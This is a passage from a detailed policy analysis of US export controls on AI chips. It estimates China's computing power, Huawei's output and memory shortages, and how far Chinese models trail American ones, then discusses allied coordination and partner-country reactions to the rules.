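| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Renting outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Nick Corvino checked the total in a companion article for ChinaTalk by adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do, from chatbots to surveillance. He found that this work needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. He then assumed that only a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment, which again gives a total of 2.8 million. The match depends heavily on that assumption, because the total would be 5.6 million if a tenth of the chips were working and 1.9 million if three-tenths were.

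A reader's comment under the first article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If officials counted operations on 16-bit numbers, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, which excludes rented chips.

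American companies have far more AI computing power than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk quotes a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, so these five would hold about 14 million, five times China's total. The ratio could be a little different, because some of the chips that Chinese companies rent may belong to these five.

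Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because signals take too long to travel to and from China, but the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with each other. The developer only has to send in the training data and collect the finished model. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained models in South-East Asia.

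### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Huawei designed more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch's range. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei is expected to make all year.

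Other estimates differ, but they also put Huawei far behind. Feith's 2026 Senate testimony in favour of tighter controls, *AI and the American Dream*, quotes an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, makes what TrendForce calls highly optimistic assumptions, including that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026. With the mix of chips that Epoch expects, two million would still be only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's output.

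High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 430,000 use the rest of the stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Half of the chips, 750,000, use a slower, cheaper kind of memory instead. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories.

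CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to fill the gap. In late October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reported that the company would begin making HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. A month later, no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

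China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and has nearly seven times the peak performance. A Chinese company that buys the Ascend card because it can't get a B300 therefore pays about six times as much per unit of peak performance.

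Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is also slower at arithmetic than its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C. The 910C had about three-quarters of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, going by the specifications in Blablová and Rahman (2025), *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch rates the 950 at about half an H100, though the version with high-bandwidth memory reads its memory faster than the 910C did. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, and the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by The Decoder, estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of them despite the controls. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and Epoch thinks Huawei chose smaller processors because SMIC would have produced too many defective large ones.

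Feith reports that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to chips their main constraint. These statements are weak evidence by themselves, because the companies could use a shortage to excuse trailing or to argue for state support. Their actions are more convincing. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Corvino suggests that China may have plenty of chips for running models but too few of the better ones it needs to train them.

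### How far Chinese models trail

Press reports in 2026 often described the American lead as nearly gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to Kimi K3, which had just beaten the leading American models in a test of building web pages. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October.

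A gap of a few percentage points can hide a large difference in ability, because strong models all score near the maximum on easy tests. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On one mathematics test, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's scored 100. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. Developers can also train their models for public tests, but not easily for a test they have never seen.

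CAISI combined the results of nine tests by giving each model a capability score and each task a difficulty score. A model has even odds of completing a task whose score equals its own, and every 400 points by which its score exceeds the task's multiply those odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task should be about 14 times as high. On a task that the Chinese model completes half the time, the American one should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

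CAISI estimated the gap in months by finding the American model that V4 Pro matched. This was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI is part of the department that writes the export controls, so it isn't disinterested, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an independent analysis of Kimi K3, shows how much the choice of test matters. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests by a method like CAISI's, Kimi K3 trailed by about five months. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to short coding tasks and work by agents, it trailed by a month and a half.

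| Chinese model, 2026 | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI | About 6 |
| Kimi K3, July | Epoch's index, from scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis, from scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

There are fewer broad measures from the autumn. Tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability gave a gap of four to seven months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. A fair estimate for late 2026 is about six months, with a plausible range of four to nine.

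That is close to the average since the controls began. Epoch AI found that from 2023 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on its index, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap seems to have narrowed between April and July 2026, but has neither closed nor widened steadily. A steady gap in months can still mean a growing gap in ability if American models are improving faster than before.

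These figures probably understate the American lead somewhat, because they count from release. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Government reviews before release and longer safety testing also delay American models more than Chinese ones.

Heim and colleagues found that training runs double in size every six months. At that rate, by a rough calculation, a country with half as much computing power as another should reach a given size of training run six months later. China, with a fifth as much as the five American companies, should be about 14 months behind.

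The measured gap is less than half that. Chinese developers may have made up the difference by adopting published methods and by distillation. The five American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers around the world, so they don't put five times as much into training. The calculation can't show how much the controls achieved, because Chinese companies with unlimited chips might have caught up completely or taken the lead.

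### Models trained on permitted chips

Gupta and Reddie cite Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, which are evidence that Chinese firms can do well on permitted chips. But DeepSeek used H800s, so R1 mainly shows that the 2022 limit on links between chips was easy to work around. It is much weaker evidence about the stricter rules of October 2023.

Supporters of the controls also reply that efficient methods help everyone. If a new technique cuts the computing power needed for training by two-thirds, a company with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 30,000, and one with 100,000 can do what used to take 300,000. The larger company keeps its tenfold advantage. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American developers could use them too.

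This reply works for a race, but not for a capability that needs a fixed amount of computing, such as nuclear weapons design. Efficiency gains also don't always help both sides equally. Epoch notes that methods needing less memory bandwidth would ease the constraints on both Huawei and Nvidia. They would probably help Huawei more, because memory is the main limit on its output.

### Whether the controls built up Chinese chipmakers

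Critics also argue that controls help China in the long run by forcing its companies to buy Chinese chips. Huawei has gained customers. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and in May 2025 Huang put its share at 50 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

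More customers could also help Huawei improve its software. Nvidia improved CUDA partly by learning from AI companies that pushed its chips to their limits. Epoch thinks Chinese developers could now do the same for CANN, Huawei's equivalent, which remains years behind. These developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

Some of the growth has other causes. Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, explains that the worldwide memory shortage raised CXMT's profits, which gave it more money to spend on high-bandwidth memory. That would have happened without any American rule, although the rule does leave CXMT with few competitors. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls, so controls can't be what drives its industrial policy. He is right about that, but these successes are also a reason to expect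 China to do well in chips eventually.

Chinese chipmakers have grown so far, but they haven't caught up. Blablová and Rahman found that the performance gap between the best Chinese and Western chips shrank from tenfold in 2018 to threefold by mid-2025. Epoch now estimates that Nvidia's B300 has about seven times the performance of the Ascend 950, and expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027. The two comparisons use different numerical precisions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap has clearly gone from narrowing to widening. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. SMIC can't easily close that gap without the Dutch lithography machines that the controls prevent it from getting.

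Epoch calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That would still be four to six times as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates China had from all sources. These numbers are fairly reassuring for a government that wants to stay ahead, but much less so for one that wants to keep China from a particular military use of AI.

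### Failed controls and leaky ones

A strong Chinese model could mean that the controls failed because its developer did not need the chips that Washington denied it. Better enforcement would then achieve little. The developer could also have used American chips that got past the controls, in which case better enforcement would slow the developer down.

Most of the evidence points to leaks in the controls. About two-thirds of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate comes from American chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented. Many of Huawei's own chips contain Taiwanese processors and Korean memory. Nvidia and AMD sold about 400,000 H100-equivalents of chips such as the H800 and H20 in China, but these sales were not leaks, because BIS's rules allowed them.

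None of this proves that stricter rules would have widened the gap between models. Chinese developers have never had to work without American chips, so nobody knows how well they would adapt.

The closest thing to an experiment on the controls' effect is beginning now. Huawei is using up its foreign memory, Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed chips, and foreign data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get licences for their large Chinese customers. Any effect will take months to appear, because developers are training this winter's models on chips they already own or rent.

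The best evidence would be the hardware used to train the next leading Chinese models. If a company trained one entirely on Ascend chips and still trailed by about six months, critics would have a much stronger case that the controls had failed. If the gap grew to a year as the rentals ended, earlier models had probably depended on leaks. An early sign will be when Moonshot and Z.ai match Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. The scaling01 analysis predicted that they would do so around the end of December 2026, nearly nine months after Anthropic announced that model. A much later date would suggest that Chinese progress was slowing, although the forecast for Z.ai ranges from late October to late April.

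Huawei's shipments could show whether it is still getting foreign memory. Epoch expects about 750,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips to use high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei makes as many in 2027 while most memory chips from China's CXMT still don't work, it must be getting foreign memory.

A slowdown could also come from American companies' current efforts to stop distillation, and Ahmed blames both those efforts and the export controls. Prices should help to separate the two causes. If Chinese developers are short of computing power, they will pay more for rented servers and smuggled chips as the new rule takes effect, whereas losing access to Claude's answers wouldn't by itself do much to raise the price of an H200.

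## Whether allies can hold a control together

A buyer refused by one country can try another, so a control usually works only if the governments of all the main suppliers refuse the same buyers. The number of governments that must agree varies a good deal between sensors, chips, model weights and access.

| Item | Where the main suppliers are |
|---|---|
| AI chips | Designers in the United States, factories in Taiwan, memory makers in South Korea and the United States |
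| Chipmaking tools | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States |
| Weights of leading models | The United States, with China some months behind |
| Rented chips | Any country with a large data centre |
| Thermal cameras | Many countries, including China, France, Israel and the United States |

Chipmaking tools come from the smallest group of countries. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Tokyo Electron in Japan sells nearly all the machines that prepare silicon wafers for that step. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make much of the rest. If those three governments agree on controls, a new factory elsewhere has almost no way to get the equipment for the most advanced chips. An agreement on thermal cameras would have to include China, which also makes them.

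### CoCom and Wassenaar

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran a joint embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). By the end its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. A government needed the committee's approval before it could let a company sell the more sensitive items there, and any member could veto the sale. CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors, so each government policed its own exporters.

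CoCom's best-known failure happened in Japan. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary, shipped computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Some could shape a large propeller along nine axes, producing smoother blades that make less noise under water. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. CoCom's rules barred the sale, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model, and the ministry allowed the export without referring the case to CoCom in Paris.

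CoCom learned of Toshiba Machine's sale to the Soviet Union only in December 1985, when a former employee of the trading company involved reported it in a letter. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. By mid-1987 the case was a public scandal. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Experts still disagree about how much the machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter, since some submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived.

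The veto didn't stop the sale because nobody put the sale to a vote. An official in one member state had accepted a false description, much as Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary allegedly accepted Flying Tiger Tech's promise to install the servers in Taiwan. American pressure afterwards led Japan to raise its penalties for illegal exports within months, and in 1988 Congress shut Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company out of the American market for three years.

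CoCom closed after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its 42 members agree on common lists, but each decides for itself which sales to allow and, unlike in CoCom, none can veto another's. Members need consensus to change the lists, and Russia has been a member from the start. China has never joined.

Consensus is hard to reach among 42 governments. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all 42 would accept it only about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a group of three. The odds are usually better in practice because governments bargain and follow each other's lead, but they are much worse when a proposal is meant to restrict one of the members. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the group has agreed to only modest changes.

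### Small groups and chipmaking tools

Governments that want new controls have therefore increasingly worked in small groups, which do not need Russia's agreement. In September 2024, BIS began requiring export licences for quantum computers and some advanced chip technology, but waived most of the requirement for countries that adopted the same controls. Japan, Britain and Canada were among the first to qualify.

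The most important agreement among a small group of allies covers chipmaking tools. When the United States restricted its toolmakers in October 2022, their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell to China. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023, and the Netherlands and Japan then wrote their own rules. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July 2023. The Netherlands did the same on 1 September for the more advanced versions of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines had never reached China, because the Dutch government had withheld a licence since 2019.

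Chinese factories therefore had nine to eleven months to order tools that American companies could no longer sell them. They kept buying afterwards because many older models needed no licence, and China accounted for 49 per cent of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2024.

The agreement has still lasted for more than three years, and the Netherlands has widened its controls twice. Part of the reason is American leverage. The light source in ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines comes from a factory in San Diego. When BIS extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted tools from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not tools from South Korea or Taiwan. A government that writes its own rule can therefore keep decisions about its companies at home. It also has a reason to enforce a rule it chose. Buchanan thinks Washington could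 simply have given orders to the companies, but their governments might not then have had that reason to enforce them.

The partners have complaints as well. Chatham House argues that Washington's changes of direction make it harder for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan, since their companies are heavily involved in the supply chain. For example, the American government approved Nvidia's H200 sales and collected 25 per cent while the Dutch government was holding back ASML's sales, so a Dutch minister could fairly ask whether the aim was still security.

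South Korea has a different problem, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China. In 2025 BIS withdrew the standing permission that let those factories import American tools and replaced it with approvals that last a year. The yearly renewal gives Washington a say in how two of Korea's largest companies run their plants.

### Three classes of country

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule required much more of friendly countries, because it sorted the whole world into three tiers, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes. Buyers in 18 trusted countries could have as many chips as they wanted, and buyers in embargoed countries such as China and Russia could have none. The rest of the world, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen, fell in between, and each of these countries had an allowance of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027. The Singaporean company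 Megaspeed alone imported more than twice that many chips.

There were ways round the allowance. Orders of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents didn't count towards it, and a local company that passed a security review could build up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation, but could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. CSIS points out that 49,901 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The allowance's computing power was fixed, so it would be a shrinking share of what the leading developers had.

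Malaysia had the most to lose. Its data centres had a capacity of 100 megawatts in 2023, and the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 3,500 megawatts by 2027. The chips in the national allowance would use about 62 megawatts, at 25 megawatts for every 20,000 H100s. Chips that authorised American companies installed there wouldn't have counted towards the allowance, so the rule mostly threatened other companies' projects. Part of the planned capacity was for the Chinese company ByteDance, which CSIS expected to lease 628 megawatts by 2027.

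The European complaint was about status as much as supply. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, which left out Poland and the Baltic states, among Washington's most loyal supporters over Ukraine. CSIS suggests that BIS looked for countries whose enforcement matched its own. The European Commission objected on the day the administration announced the rule. It also had a practical point, because the rule divided a single market in which most dual-use goods move freely.

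Some buyers gained from the rule. Those in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had already needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the rule gave them ways to buy some without one.

CSIS expected middle-tier countries to drift away from American technology, perhaps by building a shared set of less advanced systems or relying on open models, many of them Chinese. The prediction can't be tested, because Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. But governments can still see from the rule how Washington might rank them.

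### The June shutdown and Galileo

The June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off Europeans' access to Mythos 5, and Washington needed no other government's agreement to impose it. When Commerce relaxed the order, American operators of critical infrastructure regained access four days before anyone in Europe, although European operators defend many of the same systems. The delay was short, but it showed Europeans that they came after Americans, which helps explain why the episode angered them.

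Woodward and Rogoyski compare this kind of dependence with satellite navigation. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately blurred the civilian GPS signal, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres. It never cut Europe off, but the signal belonged to the American military, and European governments didn't want their aircraft, ships and power grids to depend on its goodwill. In 2002, after the blurring had stopped, they approved the development of Galileo, their own system. The Pentagon had lobbied against Galileo, partly because its planned signals would have overlapped with a new American military signal. The two sides settled that dispute in 2004.

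Galileo was meant to be ready in 2008 but offered its first services only in December 2016, after many billions of euros had been spent. It is now more accurate than civilian GPS for many users. A shared system can also leave a member out. Britain helped build Galileo but lost its part in the encrypted service for governments when it left the EU.

Europe built Galileo after the restriction had ended, because the United States could still restore it. Lutnick likewise withdrew the June order but reserved the right to bring the restrictions back, so the withdrawal probably did little to reassure Europeans considering an alternative.

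The comparison is weaker on what Europe could build. A navigation system does a fixed job, so a late one is still as good as its rival, whereas a European AI model that arrived ten years late would be useless. Europe could train its own models or build on open ones much sooner than that, but mostly on Nvidia chips, which Washington can also withhold. Chatham House recommends that like-minded countries spread their AI infrastructure among themselves so that no single government controls every layer. That would reduce the damage from a repeat of June but would not make Europe independent.

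### Five partners under licence

The November 2026 rule singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, and says it may also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. None of the five governments has refused to cooperate, but their offers differ considerably.

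Singapore has offered the most cooperation. Its government doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, as Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters on 17 November. But *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that he offered to help American officials check companies there and promised firm action against any that used Singapore to evade the rules. The government had already let BIS inspect Megaspeed in June 2025. It is now discussing with Washington how Singapore's users can keep "trusted access" to American technology.

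Wong also explained why Nvidia's accounts make Singapore look worse than it is. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there, because companies book orders through Singapore and have the chips sent elsewhere. The accounts therefore can't show where the chips are, and an inspector in Singapore can check only the 1 per cent used there.

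Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Within two days of the rule's announcement, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to obey it and asked Washington what it meant for services to third parties. The government also ordered operators across 117 approved projects not to deal with Megaspeed or six related companies that BIS had blacklisted.

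Johari then told parliament on 1 December that his officials couldn't enforce the controls because they had no complete record of who was importing the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes him as saying "we proposed (to the US): give us a list". The request is reasonable because exporters know their customers, and BIS will receive reports on chips going to American-owned companies in Malaysia. Washington would lose little by sharing the names, although companies might object to the public register Malaysia wants. If BIS refuses, it will be hard to punish Malaysia for failing to find the importers.

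Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Washington wants chips American companies make in Malaysia to go only to the United States, and that he is prepared to accept this. But The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he won't accept a condition that stops Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He has refused to join an embargo on China of the kind CoCom's members joined, though he hasn't rejected the November rule, which covers chips brought into Malaysia rather than chips made there.

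Thai officials were calmer. The commerce ministry stressed that the rule requires case-by-case licences and is not a ban, and put the American share of Thailand's chip imports at 0.7 per cent, according to Bangkok Biz News. That figure understates Thailand's exposure, because the rule also covers Nvidia's chips, which come from Taiwan. Posttoday (2026) reports that the finance ministry expected some delays but thought the rule could help bring order to Thailand's data centres. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points to the exemption for American-owned companies, which could give American cloud providers an advantage over their competitors in Thailand.

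Indonesia's position is less clear. In July a deputy minister complained that other countries were turning technology chokepoints into weapons and said Indonesia was "nowhere" in the AI supply chain (Juwita, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*, 2026). The government wanted to work with both China and the United States (Antara News, *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives*, 2026). By 1 December the United States was offering it a secure export arrangement (Antara News, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia*, 2026).

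Brazil is an unusual inclusion, and the rule gives no specific reason for it. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely explanation is a large data centre under construction for ByteDance's subsidiary TikTok at the port of Pecém, in the north-east. The rule may also delay a supercomputer that the federal government wants to buy (Queiroz, 2026, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*). If TikTok's project is the reason, BIS could have dealt with it through the new limit on data centres that serve Chinese companies, without making every other Brazilian buyer apply for permission.

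These are first reactions from governments that want American chips next year. Agreeing to cooperate has required little of them so far. Better evidence will come after 17 February 2027, when data centres with large Chinese customers must have licences and those governments have to decide what to do about any without one.

### China's controls on germanium and gallium

China has also restricted supplies, at times that suggest it was responding to the allies' chip controls. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rule on ASML's machines, Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need a licence from August. China produced about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium and about 60 per cent of its refined germanium. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on memory and more Chinese factories, Beijing banned sales of both metals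 to the United States.

Thermal cameras use germanium lenses because ordinary glass blocks the heat radiation they detect. Some cooled detectors and the transmitters of modern military radars contain gallium. China could therefore make sensors more expensive for the countries trying to limit its chip supply. The price of germanium in Europe roughly tripled between mid-2023 and autumn 2025. Lens makers can use other materials, including special glasses with less germanium or none, but they then have to redesign and retest the optics.

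The 2024 ban also forbade people in other countries to pass the metals on to American buyers, much as American rules still apply to Nvidia's chips once they are abroad. The ban seems to have leaked in the same way. It covered antimony, a metal used in ammunition, and in the five months after it began, the United States imported about as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico as in the previous three years combined.

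After President Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025, Beijing suspended its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States from 9 November 2025 until 27 November 2026. It kept the licence requirement, so officials could still refuse or delay any particular shipment. Western governments have started paying for new sources of both metals, and China responded to American controls in the same way. Gallium is mostly a by-product of aluminium refining and germanium of zinc smelting, so other countries could produce more of both within a few years, while China needs much longer to replace ASML.

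Beijing's controls put more pressure on America's partners than on the United States. A Dutch or Japanese company that obeys its own government's chip rules may receive its Chinese supplies late, even if that government had little say in the policy.

### How many partners each layer needs

Controlling who can make advanced chips requires agreement among about five governments: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. All five have some controls of their own. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its restricted list in June 2025 and has since prosecuted people accused of smuggling servers. This agreement is the easiest to keep because each member's companies have only a few large customers and know who they are.

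Controlling where finished chips go takes many more countries. Any country with cheap power and a port can host a data centre or a smuggler's warehouse, and if Malaysia becomes too risky, the trade can move elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule dealt with this by covering almost every country, which offended almost all of those left out of the top tier. The November rule covers five countries and offends fewer governments, but BIS will have to add others as the trade moves. So far Washington has offered partners mostly penalties, but it could reduce the burden by giving them something in return, such as the importer list that Malaysia wants or faster licences for countries that prosecute smugglers.

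The United States can cut off access to its own leading models, or refuse to send their weights abroad, without any partners. Acting alone is quick, but customers in friendly countries may later move to models that Washington can't switch off. Some of the best alternatives are Chinese, and a single company can decide to publish a model's weights. Any limit on open weights or ordinary thermal cameras would need China's cooperation, and China is the main target of the American controls.
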